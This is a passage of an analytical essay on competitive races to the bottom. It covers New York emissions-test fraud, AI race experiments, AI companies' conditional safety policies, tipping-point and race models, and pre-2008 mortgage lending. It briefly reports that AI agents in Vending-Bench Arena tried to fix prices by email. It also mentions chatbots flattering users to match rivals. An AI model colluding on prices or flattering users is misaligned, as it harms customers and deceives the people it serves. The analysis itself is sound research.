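New York State requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to test their own customers' cars. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million of these tests from 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so facilities couldn't compete by charging less, but they could attract customers by passing cars that should have failed, for instance by erasing a car's stored fault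 codes before the test. This benefited the driver and harmed everyone who breathed the exhaust.

A facility that failed a car risked losing much more than the test fee. Owners were 11% less likely to return the year after a failed test, and most facilities also did repairs. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost more than $2,200 a year, and garages typically kept about half of their income from this work as gross profit.

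Each extra facility within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, was associated with a pass rate 0.07 percentage points higher. Since only 7% of cars failed, this means about one in every 100 cars that would have failed passed instead. The first nearby rival had about three times this effect, and the pass rate kept rising with each additional rival up to about the sixth.

Crowded neighbourhoods might differ in other ways, so Bennett and colleagues compared groups that should respond differently to competition.

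| Tests | Change in pass rate for each extra nearby rival |
|---|---|
| Cars from 1996–2000, easier to cheat on | +0.25 points |
| Cars from 2001 onwards, harder to cheat on | About 0 |
| Ordinary cars | +0.11 points |
| Luxury cars, whose owners switch less often | About 0 |
| Facilities in their first year | +0.29 points |
| Established facilities | +0.07 points |

Facilities that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as police cars, had no customers to lose, and they didn't become more lenient when they had more neighbours. Together with the results for luxury cars, this is good evidence that facilities cheated to keep customers.

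Bennett and colleagues' figures support a narrower claim than their conclusion that new facilities lead the race to the bottom. With no rival nearby, new facilities had a pass rate almost one percentage point lower than established ones. On these estimates, new facilities became the more lenient group only when they had at least five rivals nearby, and just 6% of all facilities had that many.

Strict facilities could also survive near a rival. Of the facilities with a nearby rival, 9.1% were in the strictest tenth of the state, compared with 10.9% of those without one. Earlier research in California, Mexico and New York estimated that 20% to 50% of cars that should fail passed fraudulently, mostly with an older and easier test. Nearby rivals probably explain only a small part of this cheating, although drivers can also shop around beyond two city blocks.

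Similarly, Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research by Chopra and co-authors that linked fiercer competition among carmakers to more cheating. The researchers measured competition by each carmaker's market share and by the number of similar models available to buyers.

The pressure to follow a rival applies to harmful practices that customers like or don't notice. A chatbot company might have to match a rival's flattery, and a shop might have to match prices that a rival can afford only because it dumps its waste. But a rival that refuses refunds gives its customers a reason to leave, so an honest shop has less need to copy it.

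In *Competition and Misconduct*, Thanassoulis (2023) modelled when competition can sustain practices that raise profits and cause harm, such as mis-selling. In the model, a market with many small firms isn't vulnerable to these practices if firms respond to new rivals by finding a niche, or if the ethical dilemma provokes an emotional response. A snack shop could find a niche by stocking food its neighbour doesn't sell. AI agents may weaken the emotional protection, since an owner who never reads the refund emails is less likely to feel bad about them.

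### When investors compare results

Investors can put pressure on a restrained firm even if it hasn't lost any customers. Suppose investors have put $260,000 into each of two shops. The restrained shop earns $500 a week, a return of 10% a year, while the defector earns $600, a return of 12%. The restrained shop's investors may ask its manager to explain the difference, and replace the manager if the explanation doesn't satisfy them.

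They may also leave the shop alone if it pays the going rate of return, as in Dutta and Radner's model. The restrained shop can still raise money if that rate is 8%, but not if defectors become common enough to push it to 11%, even though the shop's own profits haven't changed. An owner who needs no outside money can ignore the comparison.

For AI companies, the evidence is mostly opinion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described them as racing to win market share and attract investors' cash, and called this a recipe for the worst possible outcomes. That may well be right, but it doesn't separate competition for customers from competition for investment. A company that lost funding while keeping its customers would help separate them. Fannie Mae, the mortgage company that decided to follow the market into riskier loans before 2008, is a better-documented case of a firm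 under both pressures. Investors may press AI companies harder once OpenAI and Anthropic have sold shares to the public, because shareholders can then compare their results every quarter.

### When a firm fears falling behind

Competition alone seems to have little effect on how morally people behave. For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues invited research teams to design experiments on the question. They picked 50 of the 95 designs at random and ran the 45 that the teams completed. Each of the 18,123 participants took part in either a competitive or a non-competitive version of one design, with real money at stake.

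On average, competition made behaviour worse by about 0.085 standard deviations. At that size, a random person from the competitive version would behave worse than one from the non-competitive version about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect. Results varied so much between designs that, if the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about 30% of them. The half of the designs that other teams rated more highly showed no clear effect. The result is weak evidence about firms under severe pressure, because none of the participants stood to lose a business.

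A rival's conduct may matter more than competition as such. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play companies racing to develop a technology. They played in pairs. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development and earned these points:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
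| Play Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Play Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Safe development moved a player forward one step and Unsafe development one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each later round, so it took nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

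People often played Unsafe even when the maximum risk was 90%. Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, and neither did people's appetite for risk, measured in a separate task.

The rules help explain why. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays Safe. A firm that also plays Safe throughout ties and gets 59 points. If it plays Unsafe just once, it wins the race. With a maximum setback risk of 90%, playing Unsafe once carries only a 10% risk, so the firm gets about 99 points on average. With a 60% maximum, it gets about 103. A high maximum risk therefore deters very little if a firm can win by taking a small part of it.

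The clearest pattern was that players copied their rivals. A player's odds of playing Unsafe were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played it. Someone who would otherwise have played Unsafe half the time would play it about 65% of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han hadn't planned this analysis, and they caution that it doesn't prove one player's move caused the other's.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, those further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among people who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates suggest that those further behind were less likely to play Unsafe again. Players who expected to lose also had a reason besides fear to play Unsafe, because only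 players who won or tied could suffer a setback. Those who expected to lose could therefore collect the extra points at no risk. By contrast, a real firm that falls behind can still face lawsuits.

### When following pays both firms

Sometimes a firm gains by following even though it has lost nothing. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where automatic pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. Stations may also buy software because their business is already changing. To separate the software's effect from those changes, they used adoption by each brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations.

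Stations with no local competitor did not earn higher margins after adopting the software. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it. This suggests that the software raised margins by weakening competition, since a tool that was better at setting prices should also have helped stations with no competitor.

In a two-station market, then, the first station to adopt the software doesn't get a higher margin, and its rival has no pressure from customers or investors to follow and no reason to follow out of fear. But if the rival adopts too, both stations' margins rise and drivers pay more. D(x) doesn't capture this gain because it compares the two stations while only one has the software. D(x) could be close to zero with one adopter, and the second station would still gain by following.

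*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) discusses the worry that a software supplier could become the hub of a cartel among the firms that use its product. Deployers that rent the same AI model could be in a similar position. A pricing program isn't necessarily a maximizing agent, but agents in Vending-Bench Arena also tried to fix prices, by email and without needing a shared supplier.

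### When standards rise instead

Rivals sometimes copy the stricter party. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995), after the state's car emissions limits, which were stricter than the national ones. Carmakers didn't want to lose such a large market, and designing one cleaner car could cost less than two versions. Other states later adopted California's limits, and national limits moved towards them.

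The effect is strongest when the strict market is large and separate versions are expensive. If a large market adopted strict rules for AI agents, a deployer could still give an agent one set of instructions in California and another in Nevada at almost no cost. Training two versions of a model costs more, so strict rules about models are more likely to spread than strict rules about the goals deployers set. Somebody also has to enforce a strict standard wherever it spreads. In New York, for example, garages were evading emissions rules that carmakers had designed their cars to meet.

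In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that companies can push each other to act more responsibly without any law. He describes how this "Race to the Top" works through recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have told them. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

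Amodei has an interest in thinking so, and he gives no figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the idea but worried that candidates might praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about what recruits want. He also objected that Anthropic's strategy draws its rivals into a race to build more powerful AI. Amodei partly agrees, acknowledging that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

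Recruits have this influence because AI companies compete for a small number of researchers. The owner of a vending machine doesn't need researchers, so good practice would have to spread among small deployers in some other way.

### What AI companies have promised

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, has allowed it to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment publicly and to check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

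Anthropic made its promises more conditional in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. The original 2023 policy committed the company to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safeguards weren't ready. The revision dropped that unilateral commitment and separated the measures Anthropic would take regardless of what other companies did from those it recommended for the whole industry.

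Conditional promises protect a careful company from pointlessly losing to a careless one, but they also let every other company loosen its rules once one defects. Suppose three companies keep their safeguards at level 10 and a fourth drops to level 2. If the other three only need to stay above the fourth, they could all drop to level 3. OpenAI's other conditions should prevent so large a drop, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

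In July, 1,171 employees of these companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes the same intense competitive pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

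In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom and proposed three steps:

| Step | Who has to act |
|---|---|
| Give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's | Each company; Anthropic committed to do it alone |
| Agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress | AI companies in democratic countries, with government support |
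| Coordinate with authoritarian governments | The US and other democracies |

Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November. It was willing to accept inspection on its own, but proposed that companies jointly limit the pace of progress, as one would expect if a company will accept a small disadvantage alone but wants its rivals to share a large one. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work without giving up commercial advantage.

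According to Karpf, OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf also pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. An agreed slowdown would probably suit the leader better than a company trying to catch up.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made their own proposal on November 30. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but credits competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on these limits and to require safeguards before each step up. Pachocki suggested measuring capability by how well a model predicts text.

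Kaplan replied on December 4 in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures on this measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that it misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. This is a serious problem for any conditional promise, because companies that can't tell whether a rival has broken the agreement may relax their own safeguards on a false suspicion, or keep them while the rival cheats.

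All these statements fit the fear of falling behind better than the other two reasons, because they are about what rivals might build, not about customers or funding already lost. They are also convenient, because a company that says it can't slow down alone has an excuse for not trying. OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026 without an agreement, so competition evidently leaves a leading company some room to stop, at least for a few weeks.

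### Building models and deploying agents

Training a more powerful model isn't necessarily defecting in the sense used here. An AI company could deploy the most capable model in the world with strict limits, while a shop could defect by telling last year's model to maximize profit. Training a more powerful model also puts different pressure on rivals than telling a model to maximize does.

| | Building a more capable model | Deploying a maximizing agent |
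|---|---|---|
| Cost of copying | Very high, and it takes months | Often one line of instructions |
| Who can do it | A few companies | Almost any deployer |
| Can rivals see it? | Usually, once the model is on sale | Often not |
| Cost of waiting | Perhaps a lead that rivals never close | Mainly the profit lost until the firm copies |

A firm that can copy its rivals quickly has little reason to do so early. In the invented market, a maximizing shop earns $120 a week more than a restrained one when a quarter of the shops have defected. If the restrained shop could switch in a day, it would lose about $17 for each day it waited to see whether the defectors fail. If switching took a year, it would lose more than $6,000 before it caught up. Fear of falling behind should therefore affect most deployers less than it affects AI developers, except where early customers or data give a lasting advantage.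 But because copying is easy, a norm of restraint among deployers could collapse quickly once customers started to leave.

Even rich developers that say they take the risks seriously make their most expensive forms of restraint depend on what rivals do. Small deployers with thinner profits would probably do the same, but the developers' statements are weak evidence of how much pressure those deployers face.

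The race to build better models can also change the incentives to deploy maximizing agents. A more capable model may find more ways to make money when told to maximize, although it would help restrained deployers too. Kaplan warned that limits based on predicting text would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. An agreement meant to slow the race between developers could therefore lead to models that pursue scores harder.

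Most deployers are more like New York's garages than like OpenAI or Anthropic. A mechanic could start passing bad cars immediately, inspectors often couldn't tell, and most of the harm fell on strangers. After nearly 7,000 audits in 2010 and complaints from customers, the state revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, out of more than 11,000 facilities. Even with so little risk of punishment, an extra rival on the same block changed the result for only about one failing car in 100.

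## Is there a tipping point?

Defection has a tipping point if it loses money while it is rare and makes money once it is common. Below that point, defectors give up and the norm of restraint recovers, while above it defection spreads by itself. An understaffed regulator can create a tipping point, and if penalties are long delayed, the market can pass it before anyone pays a fine.

Many markets have no tipping point. If defecting pays from the start, as in the second invented market above, one defector is enough to lead others to defect. If it pays only while few firms do it, the market settles at a mix of firms that defect and firms that don't. None of the experiments with AI agents described so far varied the share of defectors, so they can't show which kind of market real deployers are in.

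### How the net advantage moves a market

Suppose firms copy whatever earns more, and copy faster when the difference is larger. A simple rule for this is that the log-odds of the defectors' share grow at the rate D(x):

d/dt log(x/(1 − x)) = D(x)

The odds, x/(1 − x), are the number of defectors for each restrained firm. D(x) is now a yearly rate, not a sum in dollars. If it stays at 1 for a year, the odds multiply by about 2.7. Converting dollars to a yearly rate requires a guess about how quickly firms copy each other, which affects how fast the market moves but not where it stops.

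The rule assumes that firms are all alike, look only at current profits and can switch back. Three examples show how much depends on the shape of D(x).

| Net advantage | At 10% defectors | At 20% | At 40% | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 − 10x | +2 | +1 | −1 | Settles at 30% |
| −2 + 10x | −1 | 0 | +2 | Tips at 20% |
| 2 − 0.4/x | −2 | 0 | +1 | Tips at 20% |

In the first market, the advantage shrinks as defectors multiply, perhaps because they compete for the same customers. Starting from 2%, defectors reach 25% of the market in about 1.6 years and 29% in 2.4, but never pass 30%. If a scandal scares most of them off, their share climbs back to 30% unless the scandal also changes D(x).

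Biologists have a well-known model of this pattern, the hawk-dove game. Two animals meet over food worth V. Two doves share it, and a dove gives way to a hawk. Two hawks fight, each wins half the time, and the loser suffers an injury that costs C. If a share x of the animals are hawks, a hawk does better than a dove by

(V − Cx)/2

This is zero at x = V/C, so the population settles there. With V = 6 and C = 20, the formula becomes 3 − 10x and the stable share of hawks is 30%. If the value of the food exceeds the harm from injury, every animal becomes a hawk.

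Two maximizing shop agents that start a price war are much like two hawks. At the stable share, hawks and doves both earn 2.1 on average, compared with 3 if all were doves, so self-limiting defection can still cost everyone 30% of their income. Making the fights less damaging doesn't help. If agents learned to abandon a price war sooner and C fell to 10, the share of hawks would rise to 60% and average earnings would fall to 1.2.

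In the second market, defecting loses money until a fifth of firms have done it. This could happen if customers avoid the first few maximizing shops but later get used to them, or if suppliers give defectors better terms as they become more common. A market that starts with 21% defectors reaches 90% in about 2.2 years, while one that starts with 19% falls to 2% in about 2.9 years. Near the tipping point, persuading one firm in 50 to switch can decide the outcome.

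### When a regulator can handle only so many cases

The third market tips even though maximizing is equally profitable at every share. Suppose it brings each defector a gain of 2 a year, each sanction costs 10, and the regulator can sanction 4% of the market's firms a year. When 10% of firms have defected, each defector has a 40% chance of a sanction and expects to lose 4. When 20% have defected, the chance is 20% and the expected loss exactly cancels the gain. At 40%, the chance is only 10% and defecting pays. (Below 4%, the regulator can sanction every defector, so the expected loss stops at 10 and the formula no longer applies.)

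*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) makes the same point about riots, where joining becomes less risky as the crowd grows because the police are less likely to catch any one person. Doubling the regulator's capacity would move the tipping point from 20% to 40%, while doubling the gain from defecting would move it to 10%.

This result depends on which resources the regulator lacks. If New York's emissions regulators chose garages to audit at random, a cheating garage would be as likely to be audited if 5,000 garages cheated as if ten did. More cheating makes each cheat safer only if the regulator lacks the lawyers or hearing dates to act on what the audits find. The EU's AI Office could send a standard questionnaire to every company it supervises, but its small staff would probably struggle to investigate many companies at once.

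A penalty delay makes the problem worse. Before penalties begin, D(x) is simply 2, and defectors go from 2% of the market to 20% in

[log(0.20/0.80) − log(0.02/0.98)] / 2 ≈ 1.25 years

The table shows how much capacity the regulator then needs to push defection back, compared with what it had in the example.

| Penalties begin after | Share that has defected | Capacity needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 13% | More than 0.7 times |
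| 1.25 years | 20% | More than the original |
| 2 years | 53% | More than 2.6 times |
| 3 years | 89% | More than 4.5 times |

The same regulator with the same fines succeeds if it starts after one year and fails if it starts after two.

A growth rate of 2 is very fast, since it multiplies the odds by 7.4 every year. It is plausible only if rivals copy the defector, which they may be able to do by adding a line of instructions. If defectors spread only by outgrowing their rivals, a 50% yearly growth advantage would take them from 2% to 20% in about six years, and a 20% advantage would take nearly 14. Even 14 years could be fast enough to spread before enforcement catches up, since the large European fines described earlier took between six and 20 years.

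Firms may also look ahead, which the rule leaves out. A firm that expects a fine in three years has a reason to hold back now. But if it knows the regulator can handle only a few cases, it also has to guess how many other firms will have defected by then. If it expects most of them to defect, it expects to escape the fine, so a widespread belief that everyone will defect could be enough to make firms do so.

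### Firms with different thresholds

Real firms differ in how much pressure they can stand. Granovetter defined a person's threshold as the share of a group that must act before that person will. The owner in the earlier example who needs $350 a week has a threshold of about 56%.

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each of whom will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. This threshold is 0 for the first person, 1 for the second, 2 for the third, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins, and soon all 100 are rioting. But if the second person is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the first person breaks a window and nobody follows, even though the crowd's average threshold has only risen from 49.50 to 49.51.

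The general formula is

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

Here r(t) is the share of people rioting at time t, and F(r) is the share with thresholds of r or lower. The riot stops growing when F(r) = r.

A market with one defector and 99 restrained shops may therefore be very stable because the other owners care about restraint. Or it may be one more defection away from collapse because the boldest of them are waiting to see a second defector. An outsider can't tell which by counting defectors alone.

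In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) made the thresholds less exact, so people sometimes join too early, fail to join or drop out. In one version, someone whose threshold is one percentage point above the current level still joins about 45% of the time. Small gaps like the one in Granovetter's second crowd then matter much less, and the outcome becomes easier to predict. A little randomness can also start a riot without an instigator.

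Deployers can easily defect by accident, by giving an agent a vague goal and no limits. Such mistakes could push defection past a tipping point that deliberate choices would not reach. Unintended changes could also tip deployers toward restraint, for instance if a cautious new model makes many shops less aggressive at once.

Macy and Evtushenko note that Granovetter's original paper didn't test the model on data. Using it to forecast a market would require asking firms how many rivals would have to defect before they did, or inferring that number from their behavior.

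### How large a committed minority has to be

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) measured a tipping point directly, although not among firms. The researchers put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and each proposed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people who kept proposing a different name whatever happened.

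| Size of the committed minority | Groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 21% or less | 5 | The old name survived, and on average only 6% of the others were using the new one at the end |
| 25% to 31% | 5 | Most of the others switched, 72% or more in every group |

In one pair of groups, a single extra person made the difference between failure and success.

A quarter of a group can overturn a convention even when everyone else is rewarded for keeping it. In Centola and colleagues' model, people remember roughly their last 12 encounters and choose the name that would have worked best in them. If 25% of the group is committed to a new name, each other person has about a 1.4% chance of having met it in most of those encounters. Someone who has will switch for a while, which makes the next person slightly more likely to switch. With a 15% minority, the chance is only about 0.07%, so converts are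 rare and return to the old name before others join them.

*Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking* found a similar range in simulations. Committed minorities below 19% failed and those above 25% succeeded quickly. Between those sizes, the result depended on how many people were inclined to explore.

These figures are a poor guide to when AI deployers would defect. Centola and colleagues caution that 25% isn't universal. Their players earned money only by matching each other, but a deployer often defects because it earns more by doing something its rivals don't. The committed players also didn't mind losing money, whereas a firm that loses money on its maximizing agents will usually stop using them, unless its investors are very patient.

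The experiment is more relevant where firms do benefit from matching each other, such as when they choose a common standard for how agents negotiate. A committed minority could then push the market towards maximizing agents or back towards restraint.

### Races for one large prize

The best-known race models come from the AI industry, where companies may sacrifice safety to finish first. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled pairs of companies racing for a prize B that takes W rounds of safe work to reach. An unsafe company works s times as fast, but with probability p it suffers a disaster and loses everything. If the prize is much larger than anything the companies earn along the way, their average winnings per round, in units of B/W, are:

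| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe company | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe company | (1 − p)s | (1 − p)s/2 |

Companies are better off if all are safe than if all are unsafe when

p > 1 − 1/s

But safety is the more likely outcome only when

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Between them, companies tend to end up unsafe even though they would all do better if they were all safe. Below 0.33, the companies themselves gain from taking the risk.

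The factor of 3 comes from comparing how the two strategies do against a population that is half safe and half unsafe. The payoffs also give a tipping point under the log-odds rule. Writing q for (1 − p)s, defection tips at a share of

(1 − 2q)/(1 − q)

provided q is less than 1/2. If q is larger than that, a single defector is enough. With s = 1.5, this gives:

| Risk of disaster for an unsafe company | Better for the companies | Tipping point |
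|---|---|---|
| 20% | All unsafe | None, one defector is enough |
| 50% | All safe | None, one defector is enough |
| 70% | All safe | 18% |
| 75% | All safe | 40% |
| 78% | All safe | 50% |
| 90% | All safe | 82% |

So the 0.78 threshold is the risk at which the tipping point reaches half the market. At a risk of 70%, an industry that starts out safe can absorb a few defectors. Han and colleagues predict that it will still usually end up unsafe, because the companies in their model also make occasional random changes. Given enough time, chance will push the industry past the 18% tipping point, and getting back is then much harder. The thresholds alone don't show how long this takes, which matters a great deal in practice.

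A shop that earns a steady weekly income resembles a company in a very long race, where the final prize hardly matters. In Han and colleagues' main example, companies compete for an income of 4 per round and safety costs 1. With s = 1.5 and a 60% risk of disaster, these payoffs give a tipping point of about 17% if customers never discover unsafe work. If customers have a 10% chance of discovering it in each round, and the company then loses that round's income, unsafe work earns less than safe work whatever share of companies work unsafely. A modest chance of detection in every round can therefore protect restraint in a market with steady income, but it does little in a short race for a huge prize, where losing one round's income barely matters.

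Retaliation is no more effective in a short race. A company that starts out safe and then copies its rival's last move has already fallen behind by the time it responds. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which safe companies can sanction unsafe rivals, which slows both companies down. Sanctions strong enough to halt both companies made safety the more likely outcome wherever it was better for the companies. But sanctions could also suppress fast development that was worth the risk. Rewarding safe companies with extra speed didn't have this drawback.

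All these results assume that any company may compete with any other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) placed the companies in networks instead. Giving each company the same number of neighbours made almost no difference. When a few companies had many more connections than the rest, unsafe behaviour became much less common, and changing the conduct of those few could influence everyone else. This is mildly encouraging for markets with a few dominant firms, provided those firms aren't the defectors.

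### When a disaster hits every company

In Han and colleagues' basic model, the disaster falls on the company that took the risk. They found that spreading the damage among the racers didn't change their results. That makes sense in a short race, because a safe company that has lost to an unsafe one has almost nothing left to lose. In other models, companies have more at stake, so it matters more who suffers the damage.

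*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assumes that a disaster ruins every team. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, and it succeeds with probability s. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

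Suppose no team knows anybody's ability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. The cut also adds a risk of ε that the team's own project fails, which matters only if the team wins, as it does one time in n. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), so the risk of disaster is

1 − μ/(en)

as long as μ is less than en. The table shows this risk and the corresponding results when teams know more. The first two rows use μ = 1 and e = 1.

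| | Nobody knows any abilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, half the enmity | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, ability matters twice as much | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by cutting safety. The risk also rises when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak can hope to win only by taking risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close cuts safety to stay ahead.

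Much of this comes from the high enmity. If losing is as bad as a disaster, the threat of a disaster doesn't deter anyone who expects to lose. One shop can outsell another without ruining it, so most deployers are probably closer to the third row.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more companies leads them to put a larger share into speed, which makes disaster more likely. Above a critical market size, companies keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

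Dziuda explained why in an article by her university's policy school, UChicago Harris (2026). A company that drops out still suffers if a rival causes a disaster, so it may as well try to win. To use invented figures, suppose four companies are racing for a prize of 8, with a 10% risk of a disaster in which every company would lose 100, including any that stays out. A fifth company expects to lose 10 if it stays out. If it joins, the risk rises to 11%, but it has a one-in-five chance of the prize if there is no disaster, so it expects to lose only about 9.6. It therefore does better by joining, even though all five would be better off if nobody raced.

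In this model, giving each company more resources always speeds up AGI, but it can make disaster more or less likely, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size. If one company can credibly commit to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may gain.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more doubtful about unilateral restraint. In Gan's model, each of N companies also keeps some value B from surviving, whether or not it wins a commercial prize Π. If one company slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too only if

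Π/B > N(N − 2)

This condition always holds with two companies. With four, it holds only if the prize is more than eight times the value of surviving; otherwise, the rivals speed up. A larger cut can still make rivals slow down, but one company's restraint reduces the danger much less than a rule that binds them all.

Gan also separated the two reasons for racing, using a scenario with three companies and an assumed 75% risk of catastrophe.

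| What companies face | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Competition for the prize, and each counts a third of the danger it adds | 75% |
| Competition for the prize, but each counts all of the danger it adds | 33% |
| No reward for speed, but each counts a third of the danger it adds | 12% |
| A common speed chosen for their joint benefit | 6% |

The 75% is a starting assumption, so only the differences between the rows are informative. They suggest that making a defector bear all the losses from a disaster would help a lot but wouldn't stop the race. Reducing the reward for arriving first would help more in this scenario.

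### When companies can respond to each other

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their safety level once. Companies that can observe and respond to each other may do better. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate g. A company that moves ahead of that research exposes both to a disaster that would end their profits. Each company's progress raises its own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β.

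| Danger from racing | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing |
| Between the two limits | Racing or keeping pace with safety research |
| Above (1 − g)α | Keeping pace |

In the middle range, the same two companies could race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. This resembles a tipping point in expectations instead of market share. A public agreement could move the companies from racing to restraint without fines, because each would want to hold back once it believed the other would. The range is (1 − g)β wide, so it grows with the damage that each company's progress does to its rival.

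That works only if cheating comes to light soon enough. If a company can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a lead before its rival responds. In part of the range where restraint is otherwise possible, a long enough delay in detection prevents it. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals made races more dangerous. Here it helps because these companies can respond to what they learn. Deployers may have trouble responding because they can't see the instructions a rival gives its agent.

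### When a disaster hits only outsiders

In all of these race models, the companies bear at least part of the harm from a disaster. But when the harm falls on third parties, a company's own risk may be close to zero until somebody makes it pay for the damage. If p = 0 in Han and colleagues' short race, unsafe work gives a company a higher payoff whatever share of companies are unsafe. The companies are also better off if all are unsafe than if all are safe, so they face no dilemma, but their payoffs leave out the losses of the people harmed.

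The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a similar point about AI companies, which have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread widely, arrives late or is hard to trace. Courts can impose the missing risk on unsafe companies, but in a short race that risk would need to be severe. With s = 1.5, an unsafe company's chance of losing everything would have to exceed two-thirds to make even the first defector worse off.

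It takes much less to deter a shop. If dumping waste raises its income by 20%, an expected penalty of just over a sixth of that higher income makes dumping unprofitable. But the expected penalty has to stay that high no matter how many of the shop's neighbours are also dumping.

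## What happened when lenders raced to loosen standards before 2008?

American mortgage lenders that loosened their standards in the early 2000s grew faster than careful ones and took over much of the market. Many of these lenders then collapsed within about 18 months. Loosening became unprofitable only after it had spread, so it wasn't self-limiting. By then some of the executives responsible had sold shares for large sums, and much of the loss fell on people who had never made or taken out a risky loan.

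The maximizers in this case were the firms themselves, which made as many loans as they could. The restraint norm was a set of lending standards, such as proof of income, a sizeable down payment and a good credit record.

### How risky loans became profitable

A subprime loan is a mortgage for someone with a poor credit record, usually at a higher interest rate. A lender that keeps such a loan loses money if the borrower stops paying, so it has a reason to check who can afford one. Securitization weakens that reason. The lender sells its mortgages to a bank, which bundles thousands of them and sells investors the right to the repayments. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Securitization and the Mortgage Crisis* (2010) contrasts this with the older method, in which a lender funded mortgages from its customers' deposits and held on to them. (Congress had set up the commission to investigate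 the crisis.)

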